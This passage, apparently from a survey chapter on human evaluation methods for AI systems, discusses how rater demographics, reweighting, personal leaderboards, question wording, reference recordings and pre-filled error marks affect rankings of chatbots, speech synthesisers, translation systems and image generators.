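Tie rates differed greatly across the five questions, with ties making up 10% of overall judgements and 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. The chatbots may have been equally safe, or conversations about health, sport and cooking may have given them little chance to be unsafe. Either way, 1,000 comparisons yield about 900 decisive votes on the overall question but only about 350 on trust, which makes the trust ranking fragile. Grok 3 led narrowly on trust in the earlier analysis, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led in the later one.

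Raters aged 55 and over also declared more overall ties than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% compared with 9.7%). A tie counts as half a win for each side, so extra ties pull every system's score towards the middle without changing the order.

### Reweighting a sample to match a population

HUMAINE recruited similar numbers from groups of very different sizes, so its raw votes over-represent small groups. Petrova and colleagues corrected for this with post-stratification, which replaces each group's share of the sample with its share of the population:

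adjusted result = sum over groups of (census share × result in that group)

In the earlier example, a sample split equally between the two groups gives A 52.5% of the votes. If the first group is only 28% of the population, weighting the same votes to match the population lowers A's share to 0.28 × 60% + 0.72 × 45%, or 49.2%, which puts B ahead.

The correction reduces precision because it counts some people's votes more than others'. In this example, the result from 1,000 weighted votes is about as precise as one from 840 votes in a sample with the right proportions. The loss is far greater when a group is nearly absent. If a group makes up a fifth of the population but supplies only 20 of the 1,000 votes, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 380 votes in a correctly proportioned sample.

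Reweighting also assumes that the raters from each group resemble the rest of that group. A 60-year-old who takes paid surveys online may want different things from a chatbot than a 60-year-old who never does, and census figures can't correct for that. Reweighting also can't correct for traits left out of the weights, and Petrova and colleagues list gender, education and social class as possible additions. The method can't be used for countries with no raters, or in arenas that have no demographic data on their voters.

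HUMAINE's model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics are additive. HUMAINE tested this using tie rates. Combinations of two traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the traits and the country. Some of that is probably noise. Only 26 observations came from Black supporters of the party Reform UK, and in a group of that size chance typically moves the tie rate by about six percentage points. The test also can't show whether people with particular combinations of traits prefer different systems, because it measured only how often they chose a tie.

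### Chatbot preferences across countries and languages

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 chatbots in late 2023. The sample included 300 people each from Britain and the US, selected to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked about their values, controversial subjects, and anything they liked. Up to four chatbots answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team told the chatbots to stay within 50 words so that length would not determine the scores.

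Rankings varied considerably by region. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. However, these are among the largest moves of any system, and the regional groups were much smaller than the full sample. In random samples of 100 people from the whole pool, the scores of the top ten systems became hard to separate. Random groups the size of the African sample would therefore also have moved some systems several places. Only a comparison with such groups could show how much of Mistral 7B's seven-place rise reflects African preferences.

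Model rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B ranked high for controversial conversations but not for unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Since groups differed somewhat in what they discussed (older people asked more about elections and travel), some apparent differences in taste may be differences in subject. But subject doesn't explain all of them, because people still preferred different answers within clusters of nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists.

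Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one chatbot for everyone. Chatbots chosen by 100 American men served the US sample less well than those chosen by a representative 100 Americans. Chatbots chosen by 100 white Americans served the sample as a whole better than the representative group's choices, but served non-white people worse. Even the most popular chatbot in the US sample was a participant's favourite among the four on offer only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

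Language can reverse the order of strong systems. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped votes from LMArena (now Arena) by the language of the request and looked for pairs of chatbots that different language groups ranked in opposite orders. For the five most divisive pairs, two different groups drawn at random, with larger groups more likely to be drawn, disagreed about the winner 42% to 47% of the time. The split was usually between English and languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better than Claude Opus 4 Thinking in languages other than English, although Claude was stronger overall.

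These five pairs are extreme cases, and they don't show that Polish speakers have different tastes. A chatbot may write better English than Polish, so the same bilingual voter could prefer one system in English and another in Polish. A company with Polish customers needs the Polish ranking whatever the cause, but a team that wants to predict how Polish people will judge English answers would learn little from it.

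### Images: different scores, mostly the same leaders

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked people in ten countries to judge pictures of local customs, such as a Hindu wedding or an Iranian family praying at home. Each picture came from one of four image generators and was scored by three raters from the country it depicted. GPT-Image averaged 0.85 out of 1 for how well its pictures matched the request, followed by Imagen 3 at 0.79, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 0.66 and Flux at 0.63. GPT-Image led in every country, and Imagen 3 was generally second. Flux and Stable Diffusion were only 0.03 apart on average, and Flux scored higher in Germany, Poland and Iran.

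Raters in Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several criteria. Raters in each country judged only that country's requests, so the lower scores could reflect either stricter raters or worse pictures of Asian customs. The country differences in speech ratings were similarly hard to interpret. In the picture ratings, the clear lead held when both the raters and the requests changed, but the small one did not.

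Demographic groups can differ only slightly, on average, in how harmful they judge content to be. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built the DIVE dataset from 637 raters spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The raters scored the harmfulness of 1,000 generated images, shown with the prompts that produced them. If a randomly chosen woman and man scored the same kind of image, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. A Black rater had a 57% chance of scoring higher than a white rater. The comparison between raters under 28 and those aged 44 or over gave 50.3%, a negligible difference.

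Individuals disagreed far more than these averages suggest. Krippendorff's alpha across all raters was 0.24. Young Black raters were the most cohesive group, but they agreed with one another only about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. The team had picked images that divided earlier raters, so a more ordinary set would probably show less disagreement.

Small average differences between groups can still change decisions about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews with five raters per image. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else passed as safe. Differences were smaller in most other categories.

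DIVE does not rank image generators, so it can't show whether these differences would alter a ranking. They could alter it if one generator tended to produce ethnic stereotypes, another tended to produce gore, and one group of raters was more sensitive to stereotypes.

### Does everyone need a personal ranking?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking of up to 20 chatbots for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. With Bradley-Terry scores, the rank correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57% of users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a chatbot.

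The same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 when the team used Elo instead of Bradley-Terry. The users' tastes can't explain that difference, because only the formula changed. Bradley-Terry estimates are unstable with so few votes. If a chatbot has won its only contest with a user, its estimated strength is infinite, so one lucky win can put it at the top. Elo starts every system at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, so a rarely seen system stays near the middle. The researchers suggest that Bradley-Terry may be better at capturing individual preferences, but instability is the more likely explanation.

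How high could the correlation have been if everyone had the same taste? The average user wrote 59 queries. With two chatbots per vote, that is about six appearances for each of 20 chatbots. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Suppose the chatbots' true win rates have a standard deviation of 12 points. One user's observed win rates would then correlate with the true ones at about

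12 / √(12² + 20²) = 0.51

That is not far above the Elo result, although this calculation assumes identical users. If the true win rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the figure would be 0.71, and personal taste could play a larger part. The data are compatible with real individual differences but can't show how large they are.

Gârbacea and colleagues also report that only 9.6% of the personal Bradley-Terry rankings correlated significantly with the overall one, when 5% would do so by chance. With so few votes per person, a test would miss most real correlations. The confidence interval for the average correlation across 115 users is narrow, from −0.009 to 0.095, but that doesn't make any single user's ranking more reliable. A more direct test would split each user's votes in half. If the two halves agreed with each other better than with other people's votes, the user would have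 a stable personal ranking, although it could still come from what that user asks about.

The team predicted users' ratings from their topics and writing style. Compared with predicting the average user's ratings for everyone, this reduced error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. But they tested it on only 18 users and chose the prediction software's design by its results on the same 18, so the improvement looks larger than it would be for new users.

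*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of individual taste more directly. The study brought back 530 PRISM participants after about two years for a blind comparison of four chatbots. The first was a standard Llama chatbot, the second was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together, the third was also adapted to each person's own ratings, and the fourth was given a written profile of the participant. On a scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot trained on pooled ratings scored 4.3 points above the standard one and the personally adapted chatbot scored 5.8 points above it, so shared preferences accounted for about three quarters of the gain. When participants ranked all four after a full conversation, the two trained chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they came first.

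Changing tastes probably do not explain the small gain from personalization, since 92% of participants still agreed with what they had written about their preferences two years earlier. The training method may be partly responsible, as a better one might have learned more from each person's ratings. Part of the shared preference was for longer answers, with each additional 100 characters in the opening reply associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen.

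Individual people's judgments are also inconsistent. In 31% of the PRISM-X trials, the system a participant ranked first was not the one they had just scored highest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days. They chose the same reply in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

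Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers too readily treat disagreement as a difference in values. Some people have no settled opinion and make up an answer because they have to give one. Others understand the question differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. In the team's analysis of two datasets, including PRISM, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is a good reason to repeat some items before building personal rankings. The reversals don't prove that the remaining raters are right, because removing inconsistent raters also changes the make-up of the pool. Repeating items also can't reveal different interpretations of "helpful", since a rater can apply an unusual interpretation consistently.

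### One leaderboard or several

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Defines "Best"?* that LMArena's rankings vary with the type of request. They favour letting users build their own leaderboards, and designed a page where visitors choose which types of request count and how much. This suits buyers who know what they will use the system for, since an average dominated by other people's requests may lead them to the wrong product.

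Separate leaderboards for each group are less precise than one for the full sample. In HUMAINE, each system appeared in roughly 150 comparisons within a typical group, which gives its raw win rate a standard error of about four percentage points, compared with just over one point for the full sample. Partial pooling narrows this gap by using data from other groups. A separate group leaderboard is therefore worth having when the groups clearly prefer different systems, as young and older Americans did at the top of HUMAINE. Where groups differ only in margins or tie rates, one leaderboard for a named population, with its weights published, is more reliable and leads to the same choice. The case for fully personal leaderboards is weaker still, because one person provides far fewer votes than a group and PRISM-X gained little from individual ratings.

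Khalaf and colleagues propose a compromise for when a user's group is unknown. Their method produces a "robust lottery", a set of systems with a probability of using each, rather than a single winner. It chooses the probabilities that maximize the worst-case win rate across all opponents and all plausible mixtures of groups.

For example, in the two groups from the start of this section, a service that always uses A has a worst win rate of 45%, against B in the second group, and one that always uses B has a worst win rate of 40%, against A in the first. Using A for two thirds of requests and B for the rest raises the worst win rate to 46.7% in either group, if a system matched against itself counts as a draw. On LMArena's votes, the version that ignores language groups chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version divided its choices among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick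 and Claude Opus 4.

Few services would want to pick a chatbot at random for each customer, but they can use the set as a shortlist. A service that knows which group a customer belongs to doesn't need a lottery. It can use A for the first group, where A beats B 60% of the time, and B for the second, where B beats A 55% of the time.

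## Instructions, scales and the design of the rating page

A rater whose tastes never change can still rank two systems differently on two rating pages. The wording directs the rater's attention, and the layout limits what the rater can see. Suppose systems A and B differ in several qualities, such as accuracy, fluency and consistency from one sentence to the next. The gap between their average scores is then roughly

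measured gap = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + ... + noise

Each d is the difference between A and B in one quality, and each w is the weight raters give that quality on this page. If a new page changes the weights, it measures something else, so collecting more ratings will not reproduce the old result. If the new page only reduces noise, the team needs fewer ratings to get the same result.

### The question and the scale

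Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, asked creative professionals several questions about the same outputs. In one task, four image generators made small corrections to nearly finished advertisements, and the raters scored the results from 1 to 5 for following the request, usability and visual appeal. Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image scored almost the same on following the request, at 4.00 and 4.03, but Seedream led by 3.90 to 2.97 on visual appeal. When the raters chose the image they preferred from each pair, Seedream again led, by 0.367 to 0.133 on the benchmark's measure of wins.

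Only five people judged each kind of work, so another five might disagree about the size of that lead. But the same people saw the same pictures each time, so a change of raters can't explain why a gap of almost a full point appeared on one question and not on another. The choice of question affected the noise as well as the ranking, since raters agreed more about whether a picture followed the request than about how good it looked.

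Speech researchers usually ask listeners to rate "naturalness", which leaves them to decide how much each quality of the voice should count. The field has no clear definition of the word, so Shirali-Shahreza and Penn (2023), in *Better Replacement for TTS Naturalness Evaluation*, asked participants after an ordinary listening test what they had taken it to mean. If one listener thinks of a human-sounding voice and another of lively intonation, their average score combines the two qualities in proportions that no one chose.

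Readers of a published score often can't tell what question the raters were asked. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that most did not report the scale's labels, its steps or the instructions. Many did not make clear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. Recordings of real people scored higher on average in papers that asked about quality, but the papers also differed in their recordings and listeners, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the question made the difference.

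The team therefore ran its own tests with identical clips, changing only the instructions and the size of the steps on the scale. Both changes affected the MOS of only some systems, so they could also alter the gaps between systems. The gaps also changed in Chiang and colleagues' tests, where the synthesiser VITS scored far better for distortion than for naturalness.

It is less obvious why step size should matter, because rounding alone adds little noise. If opinions are spread evenly between the marks, rounding to whole points adds a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, and rounding to half points adds 1/48, or 0.021. When raters' scores have a standard deviation of about one point, moving from whole to half points reduces the number of ratings needed for the same precision by only about 6%.

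How people round can have a larger effect. If raters think one voice deserves 4.0 and another 4.5, but keep 5 for speech they can't fault, both voices get 4 on a whole-point scale and the gap disappears. If they round up instead, the gap becomes a full point. With half-point steps, it is 0.5. Google's listening tests used half points and Chiang's team used whole ones, so the gaps they report near the top of the scale may not be comparable.

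### A reference turns "how good?" into "how close?"

The reference recording in a MUSHRA test suits codecs, because a codec is supposed to reproduce its input speech. A speech synthesiser has no single correct output, since people can read the same sentence aloud with different stress, speed and mood.

Suppose listeners rating each clip on its own would give a recording 80 out of 100, because the speaker sounds tired, and a synthetic voice 90. If the page presents the recording as the standard, raters who score closeness to it will give the recording 100 and the synthetic voice less. The synthetic voice then loses points for every difference from the recording, including improvements. Collecting more ratings would make the scores more precise but would not reduce this bias.

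Removing the reference creates the opposite risk, because listeners may not notice that a system has changed the words. In Sach and colleagues' speech-cleaning contest, listeners heard no original, and a system that replaced words with clear but wrong sounds got the highest English score. *MlCodecTestBattery* (2026), a draft internet standard for testing codecs built with machine learning, recommends a reference because generative models can invent sounds. A team testing synthetic voices could instead leave out the reference when asking about pleasantness and check the words separately against the script.

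The draft adopts a format from *MUSHRA–1S* (2025), which puts one system on the page with a fixed reference and a fixed anchor. The format is meant to come close to the sensitivity of MUSHRA without fitting every system onto one page. The paper describes an older alternative, in which listeners rate how much worse a clip sounds than the reference, as less sensitive and prone to scores bunching at the top when quality is high. The fixed anchor and reference hold both ends of the scale in place, but raters still judge closeness to the reference, so the format still penalizes a synthetic voice that improves on the recording.

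WMT's Chinese–English ratings of 2020 had a similar weakness, because raters compared each translation with a human one instead of the source text.

### Single sentences or whole documents

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a machine had matched professional translators. It defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations on a test set. Bilingual crowd workers scored each translation against the Chinese source, as *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes, and their scores for the machine and human translations did not differ significantly.

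Under this definition, a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach. In Wei and colleagues' English–French figures, 856 judgements are enough to detect a two-point difference 95% of the time. If raters who see only single sentences noticed half of that difference, the same number of judgements would miss it about half the time, and each miss would count as parity.

Raters who see only single sentences can't detect inconsistencies between them. If a system translates a company's name one way in the first sentence and another way in the next, each sentence can look perfect alone, but a reader of the whole article may think there are two companies. Showing sentences in isolation therefore sets the weight of consistency to zero in the formula for the measured gap. If the machine is slightly better within sentences and clearly worse across them, adding context can change which translation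 raters prefer.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had raters compare human and machine translations from the same Chinese–English news task for accuracy and fluency. The raters sometimes saw isolated sentences and sometimes whole documents, and they preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw documents. They made pairwise choices in both conditions, so the pairwise format can't explain the difference.

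In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) re-examined the claim that machine translation had reached parity with human translation. They considered whether context, the raters' translation skill and the original language of the source texts could explain the result. Some of the Chinese sources were themselves translations, which tend to be simpler than original writing and so could be easier for a machine to translate. When the researchers kept only texts originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the machine had not reached parity. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations.

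The reversal therefore had several causes, and only one of them, context, is part of the page design. The choice of sources is part of the test set, and expertise is a property of the rater pool. Both critical studies also used pairwise choices instead of separate scores, which may have made them more sensitive than the original evaluation. Their strongest evidence comes from the contrasts within each study, where the format stayed the same.

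The dispute returned after WMT's 2019 contest, whose results suggested that machines had equalled or beaten human translators in three translation directions. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) suspected three faults in the evaluation: too little context, insufficiently skilled raters, and the use of a reference translation. Toral ran a new evaluation that addressed all three and rejected every claim except parity for English–German. Changing all three at once was a sensible way to check the claims, but it doesn't show how much each fault contributed.

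### Four ways to judge the same pictures

Image researchers often ask whether a picture matches its prompt, which sounds like a single question. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 ratings of pictures from four generators using four page designs:

- **Overall score:** the rater gives the picture one score for how well it matches the prompt.
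- **Word by word:** the rater judges each word of the prompt separately.
- **Questions:** the rater answers questions about the picture that a program has derived from the prompt.
- **Side by side:** the rater sees two generators' pictures and chooses the better match.

The team used two sets of about 1,000 prompts, one collected from existing datasets and the other written with the help of a language model to test particular skills, such as counting or rendering text. The table gives the average scores, converted to a 0 to 1 scale, for the three designs in which raters judged one picture at a time.

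| Generator | Collected: words | Collected: overall | Collected: questions | Skills: words | Skills: overall | Skills: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

With the collected prompts, the word and overall designs rank the generators in the same order. The question design also puts SDXL first but reverses the other three, so it agrees with the other designs on three of the six pairs (Kendall's tau of zero). With the skill prompts, all three designs put Muse first and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last, and the middle two are within 0.01 of each other.

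Sampling noise is a poor explanation for the largest reversal, in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 0.12 higher than Imagen on the word page and 0.08 lower on the question page. Given the spread of the scores and about 1,000 prompts, each gap is roughly ten times its standard error if the prompts are independent, so collecting more ratings would not remove the reversal.

In one of the team's examples, the prompt asked for a scene without cars, but the program mistakenly wrote a question about whether there were cars. Raters who judged the prompt word by word gave all four pictures full marks, while the same pictures scored between 0.5 and 0.67 under the question design. Other disagreements came from the prompts. Raters may not know what a bottle of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru looks like, and they can reasonably disagree about what makes a sculpture futuristic.

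Wiles and colleagues then kept only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed, 725 of the skill prompts and 531 of the collected ones. All four designs ranked the generators alike on the remaining skill prompts, but some conflicts persisted on the collected ones. This filter helps show which generator follows clear instructions. It also removes the ambiguous requests that real users make, so the designs agree partly because they are compared on a narrower set of prompts.

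The designs agreed more about the generators than about individual pictures. On the filtered prompts, each of the three single-picture designs correctly predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of prompts cancels many of these disagreements, but a team that uses the ratings to select individual pictures or train a model doesn't get this benefit.

Raters agreed less with each other on the side-by-side page than on the word or question pages, whereas in the Google speech tests direct comparisons were more repeatable. Even excellent raters will split at random when two pictures match the prompt equally well, so low agreement can mean that the outputs are close and doesn't by itself show that the page is worse.

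### One translation or two on the page

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats in which professional translators rated the same translations. In ordinary MQM, raters marked the errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they marked errors in two translations shown together. In the third, they chose the better translation on a five-point scale that included a tie, without marking errors.

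The study covered news texts from WMT's 2023 contest, with five pairs of systems for Chinese–English and five for English–German. An automatic metric had found no significant difference within any pair, which made the test difficult. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

| Result (Chinese–English, English–German) | MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
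| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.24 |
| Ties between two translations | 7%, 7% | 17%, 12% | 19%, 16% |
| Pairs of systems that differ significantly | 3 of 5, 3 of 5 | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 | 5 of 5, 3 of 5 |

The two translations often contained the same error. In ordinary MQM, raters marked it consistently in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they saw the translations together, these figures rose to 68% and 79%. This also explains the extra ties, because a rater who notices a shared error in only one translation records a difference that doesn't exist.

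Consistency also improved between systems that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%, which direct comparison can't explain. Song and colleagues suggest that seeing pairs sharpened the raters' standards. But the translators did the ordinary MQM in 2023 and the other two tasks in 2024, so another year's experience or having seen the same translations before may also have helped.

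All three formats ranked the two systems in the same order for nine of the ten pairs, and in the tenth the conflicting result was not significant. Whether a difference was significant varied more between formats. For example, a human English–German translation ranked above GPT-4 in all three, but the difference was significant only in ordinary MQM and in the choice-only format.

Song and colleagues warn that a simple choice may miss subtle differences because it produces so many ties, but their results don't show much loss. The choice-only format found significant differences in eight of the ten pairs, compared with six for each MQM format, and cost about a third less than ordinary MQM. All three counts may be somewhat high, because the test compared individual segments, and segments from one document are not independent. The choice-only format looks like better value for a team that needs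 only a ranking, but a team that wants to repair its system still needs the error marks.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six pages in a paper that they wrote in 2022 and published in 2026. Their 360 participants used one of these:

1. a slider for one output
2. a choice between two outputs, with ties allowed
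3. several outputs with a slider each
4. a ranking of several outputs without ties
5. a ranking with ties
6. a ranking with ties in which people could leave gaps to show how much better one output was

Participants helped software shorten news articles or adjust the colours of photographs, with 30 people for each combination of page and task. The software used their answers to choose what to show next, so people on different pages saw different outputs. The study therefore shows how people respond to the six pages, but not whether the pages would produce similar rankings of a fixed set of systems.

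People with one slider spent longer on each output than people with several sliders, and went through more rounds before they were satisfied. In the article task, people whose page did not allow ties chose "I don't know" more often than those who could rank outputs as equal. The same uncertainty can therefore affect a ranking differently depending on the page, because organisers may count a tie as half a win for each system but discard an "I don't know".

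Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with gaps, reporting that it did best in both tasks. Their figures support this for photographs but only weakly for articles. In the article task, participants who used it rated the results significantly higher than those who used one slider, but not significantly higher than those who used several sliders. The software's estimate of how much people liked the results was also no better than with the other two ranking pages. It is safer to conclude that showing several outputs together reduces the judging time per output.

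### WMT's changes of method

WMT has moved between rating formats for almost two decades. Its early five-point scores for accuracy and fluency gave poor agreement between raters, so the organisers asked people to rank five translations at once. Each ranking yields ten pairwise results, but these are not independent because they come from a single judgement. A ranking also doesn't record whether the best translation was excellent or merely the least bad.

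Direct assessment, in which raters score one translation from 0 to 100, restored that information. According to Song and colleagues' history of the contest, the method gives reliable results when each item receives at least 15 judgements. As machine translation improved, raters using direct assessment began to score good human translations below machine ones. WMT brought in MQM in 2021. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that by 2024 professional translators were using Error Span Annotation (ESA) to mark major and minor errors in the contest's outputs. WMT still used both MQM and ESA in 2025.

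To learn whether results from a new rating method are comparable with earlier ones, researchers have to apply both methods to the same translations. The 2020 English–German ranking changed greatly when Freitag and colleagues re-rated the outputs with MQM, but they also used different raters and judged a different share of the outputs, so the rating page explains only part of the change.

The move from MQM to ESA seems much smaller. The overlap test by Kocmi and colleagues found ESA's results as good as MQM's. Raters using ESA agreed more closely with each other and with their own earlier judgements, and they worked 32% faster, partly because they didn't have to classify each error.

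MQM and ESA weigh errors differently. MQM uses a formula that counts every major error five times as much as a minor one. In ESA, raters decide how much the errors matter when they give the final score. Kocmi and colleagues also calculated ESA scores from the error marks alone, but this worked less well than using the raters' scores. A system with many small faults could therefore do better under one method than the other, even if raters find the same errors.

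The contrastive evaluation that WMT has announced for 2026 should preserve most of the clear differences if it behaves like side-by-side MQM. But Song and colleagues tested only MQM, and on only ten pairs of systems, so WMT will need its own overlap test to check this.

### When the errors are already marked

Marking errors is slow, and raters miss many of them. Evaluators can save effort by asking raters to correct existing marks made by a person or a program. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested this with professional translators and news texts from WMT's 2023 contest. Each rater corrected marks from their own first attempt, a colleague, or one of two language models, without knowing which.

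| Share of the existing marks (Chinese–English, English–German) | Own | Colleague's | Language model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81%, 83% | 62%, 67% | 48%, 48% |
| Changed | 8%, 6% | 13%, 12% | 23%, 28% |
| Deleted | 11%, 10% | 25%, 21% | 29%, 25% |
| New marks added | 30%, 41% | 59%, 55% | 174%, 202% |

Even when translators corrected their own error marks, they found many errors they had missed. The total number of marks they kept, changed or added was about 20% to 30% higher than in the first attempt, and about a third higher when they corrected a colleague's marks. Since each mark carries a penalty, a corrected MQM score will usually look worse than an ordinary one for the same translation. Teams can't compare the two directly, even though the corrected score is probably more complete.

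Riley and colleagues checked whether the extra marks were real errors by comparing groups of raters with no members in common. For English–German, two ordinary ratings agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, in about 57% of cases. When both ratings had been corrected, agreement rose to about 65%. Neither group had seen the other's marks, so copying can't explain the increase.

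Ratings that started from a language model's marks also agreed better with the corrected human ratings than ratings made from scratch did, in all but one comparison, which was a tie. Starting from the model's marks saved 12% of the time for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German. All these comparisons concern individual translations, so they don't show whether the order of the systems would change.

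The main danger is that raters accept marks they should reject. To measure this, the researchers added false major-error marks to random words that no human rater had marked. Raters kept 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. The median English–German rater kept 13.5%, but one kept 78.8%. A language model's mistakes may look more plausible than marks on random words, so these figures could understate the problem.

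If a program's false marks fell equally on all systems, accepting them would raise every penalty without changing the order. The ranking is at risk when they fall mainly on one system. Suppose that a program adds one false major error to every ten segments from system A and none to system B's. If raters keep a quarter of them, A's average penalty rises by

0.1 × 0.25 × 5 = 0.125 points per segment

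That is more than the 0.08 points that separated OPPO from eTranslation in the 2020 contest. If every rater were like the most trusting one, A's penalty would rise by 0.39. A system can also benefit if a program overlooks its errors and raters don't look beyond the marks. This is a practical concern because one of the programs in this study used GPT-4, and the 2023 contest included translations by GPT-4.

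When a program pre-fills error marks, the choice of program can affect how many errors end up marked. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), which used ESA, raters who started from a program's suggestions ended up with three times as many marked errors as raters who started from a blank page. The paper suggests that the pre-filled marks may have primed raters to notice faults. Riley's translators finished with about as many marks as they would have made from scratch, because the language models in that study had marked far fewer errors than people do. Replacing the program between two evaluations may therefore shift the scores even if the raters, the translations and the rest of the page stay the same.

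### Different measurements and better measurements

The question, the reference and the visible context all change what a test measures. A test of visual appeal can't replace one of prompt-following, and scores for isolated sentences don't show whether a machine translates articles as well as people do. Gecko's question page also measures something different from the two other pages, because it reversed large differences between generators on which those pages agreed. Results from pages that differ in these ways can both be right, and their average doesn't correspond to any question the raters answered.

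When raters still look for the same errors, showing two translations side by side or letting raters correct their own marks mainly improves precision. Both changes can affect ties, totals and statistical significance, so the scores aren't interchangeable even if the ranking of systems stays the same. Switching from MQM to ESA probably has similar effects, at least for systems with a similar mix of large and small errors.

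Finer scale steps are harmless in the middle of a scale but can create or remove a gap between systems' scores near the top. Pre-filled marks help careful raters find more errors, but they also mix a program's assessment of each system into the ratings that the team reports as human judgements.

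## The other systems in the test and the passage of time

A synthetic voice that scored 4 out of 5 ten years ago may score only 3 when a laboratory plays the same clips to new raters. People may have become harder to please now that they hear better voices every day. The laboratory has usually also dropped weak old systems from the test and added strong new ones, which can lower an old system's score too. The experiments that come closest to separating the two causes suggest that most of the drop comes from the change in the other systems.

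### How raters stretch a scale

Raters tend to use the whole scale, whatever the range of quality in the test, which researchers call range-equalizing bias. Someone who hears only excellent voices will still give the worst of them a low score, and someone who has heard a lot of robotic speech will score anything better generously.

A simple model shows what this does to a system's score:

score = (1 − λ) × fixed standard + λ × position in this test

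The fixed standard is the score a rater would give a system without regard to the others. Position in the test is scored from 1 for the worst system to 5 for the best, with the rest in proportion. λ is the weight raters give to position. The table uses a λ of only 0.2 and compares a test of five systems with a test of the best three.

| Fixed standard | Score among all five | Score among the best three |
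|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.80 | – |
| 3.0 | 2.92 | – |
| 4.0 | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| 4.2 | 4.26 | 3.88 |
| 4.5 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

The system with a fixed standard of 4.0 loses 0.64 points although its clips are the same, while the best system loses nothing. The gaps between the three systems roughly double, but the systems stay in the same order. If this were the only effect, a new comparison set would change scores and gaps but never the ranking.

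Wider gaps between scores are easier to detect, provided that the noise doesn't grow with them. Two voices that both got a 4 in a test of widely varying systems may get a 3 and a 4 in a test of similar ones, because raters now record a difference they could already hear. But if raters can't agree on which voice is better, spreading out the scores also increases the noise.

Anchors don't fully prevent the bias. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with MUSHRA tests in which researchers kept the anchors constant and varied the other clips. Scores still depended on whether most of the clips were good or bad.

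### From 187 voices to 11

Cooper and Yamagishi measured the bias by repeatedly removing the weaker half of a set of systems. They started with the 187 systems they had tested in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021). The systems came from past Blizzard Challenges, a similar contest in converting one speaker's voice into another's, and the open-source toolkit ESPnet-TTS. Some were human recordings.

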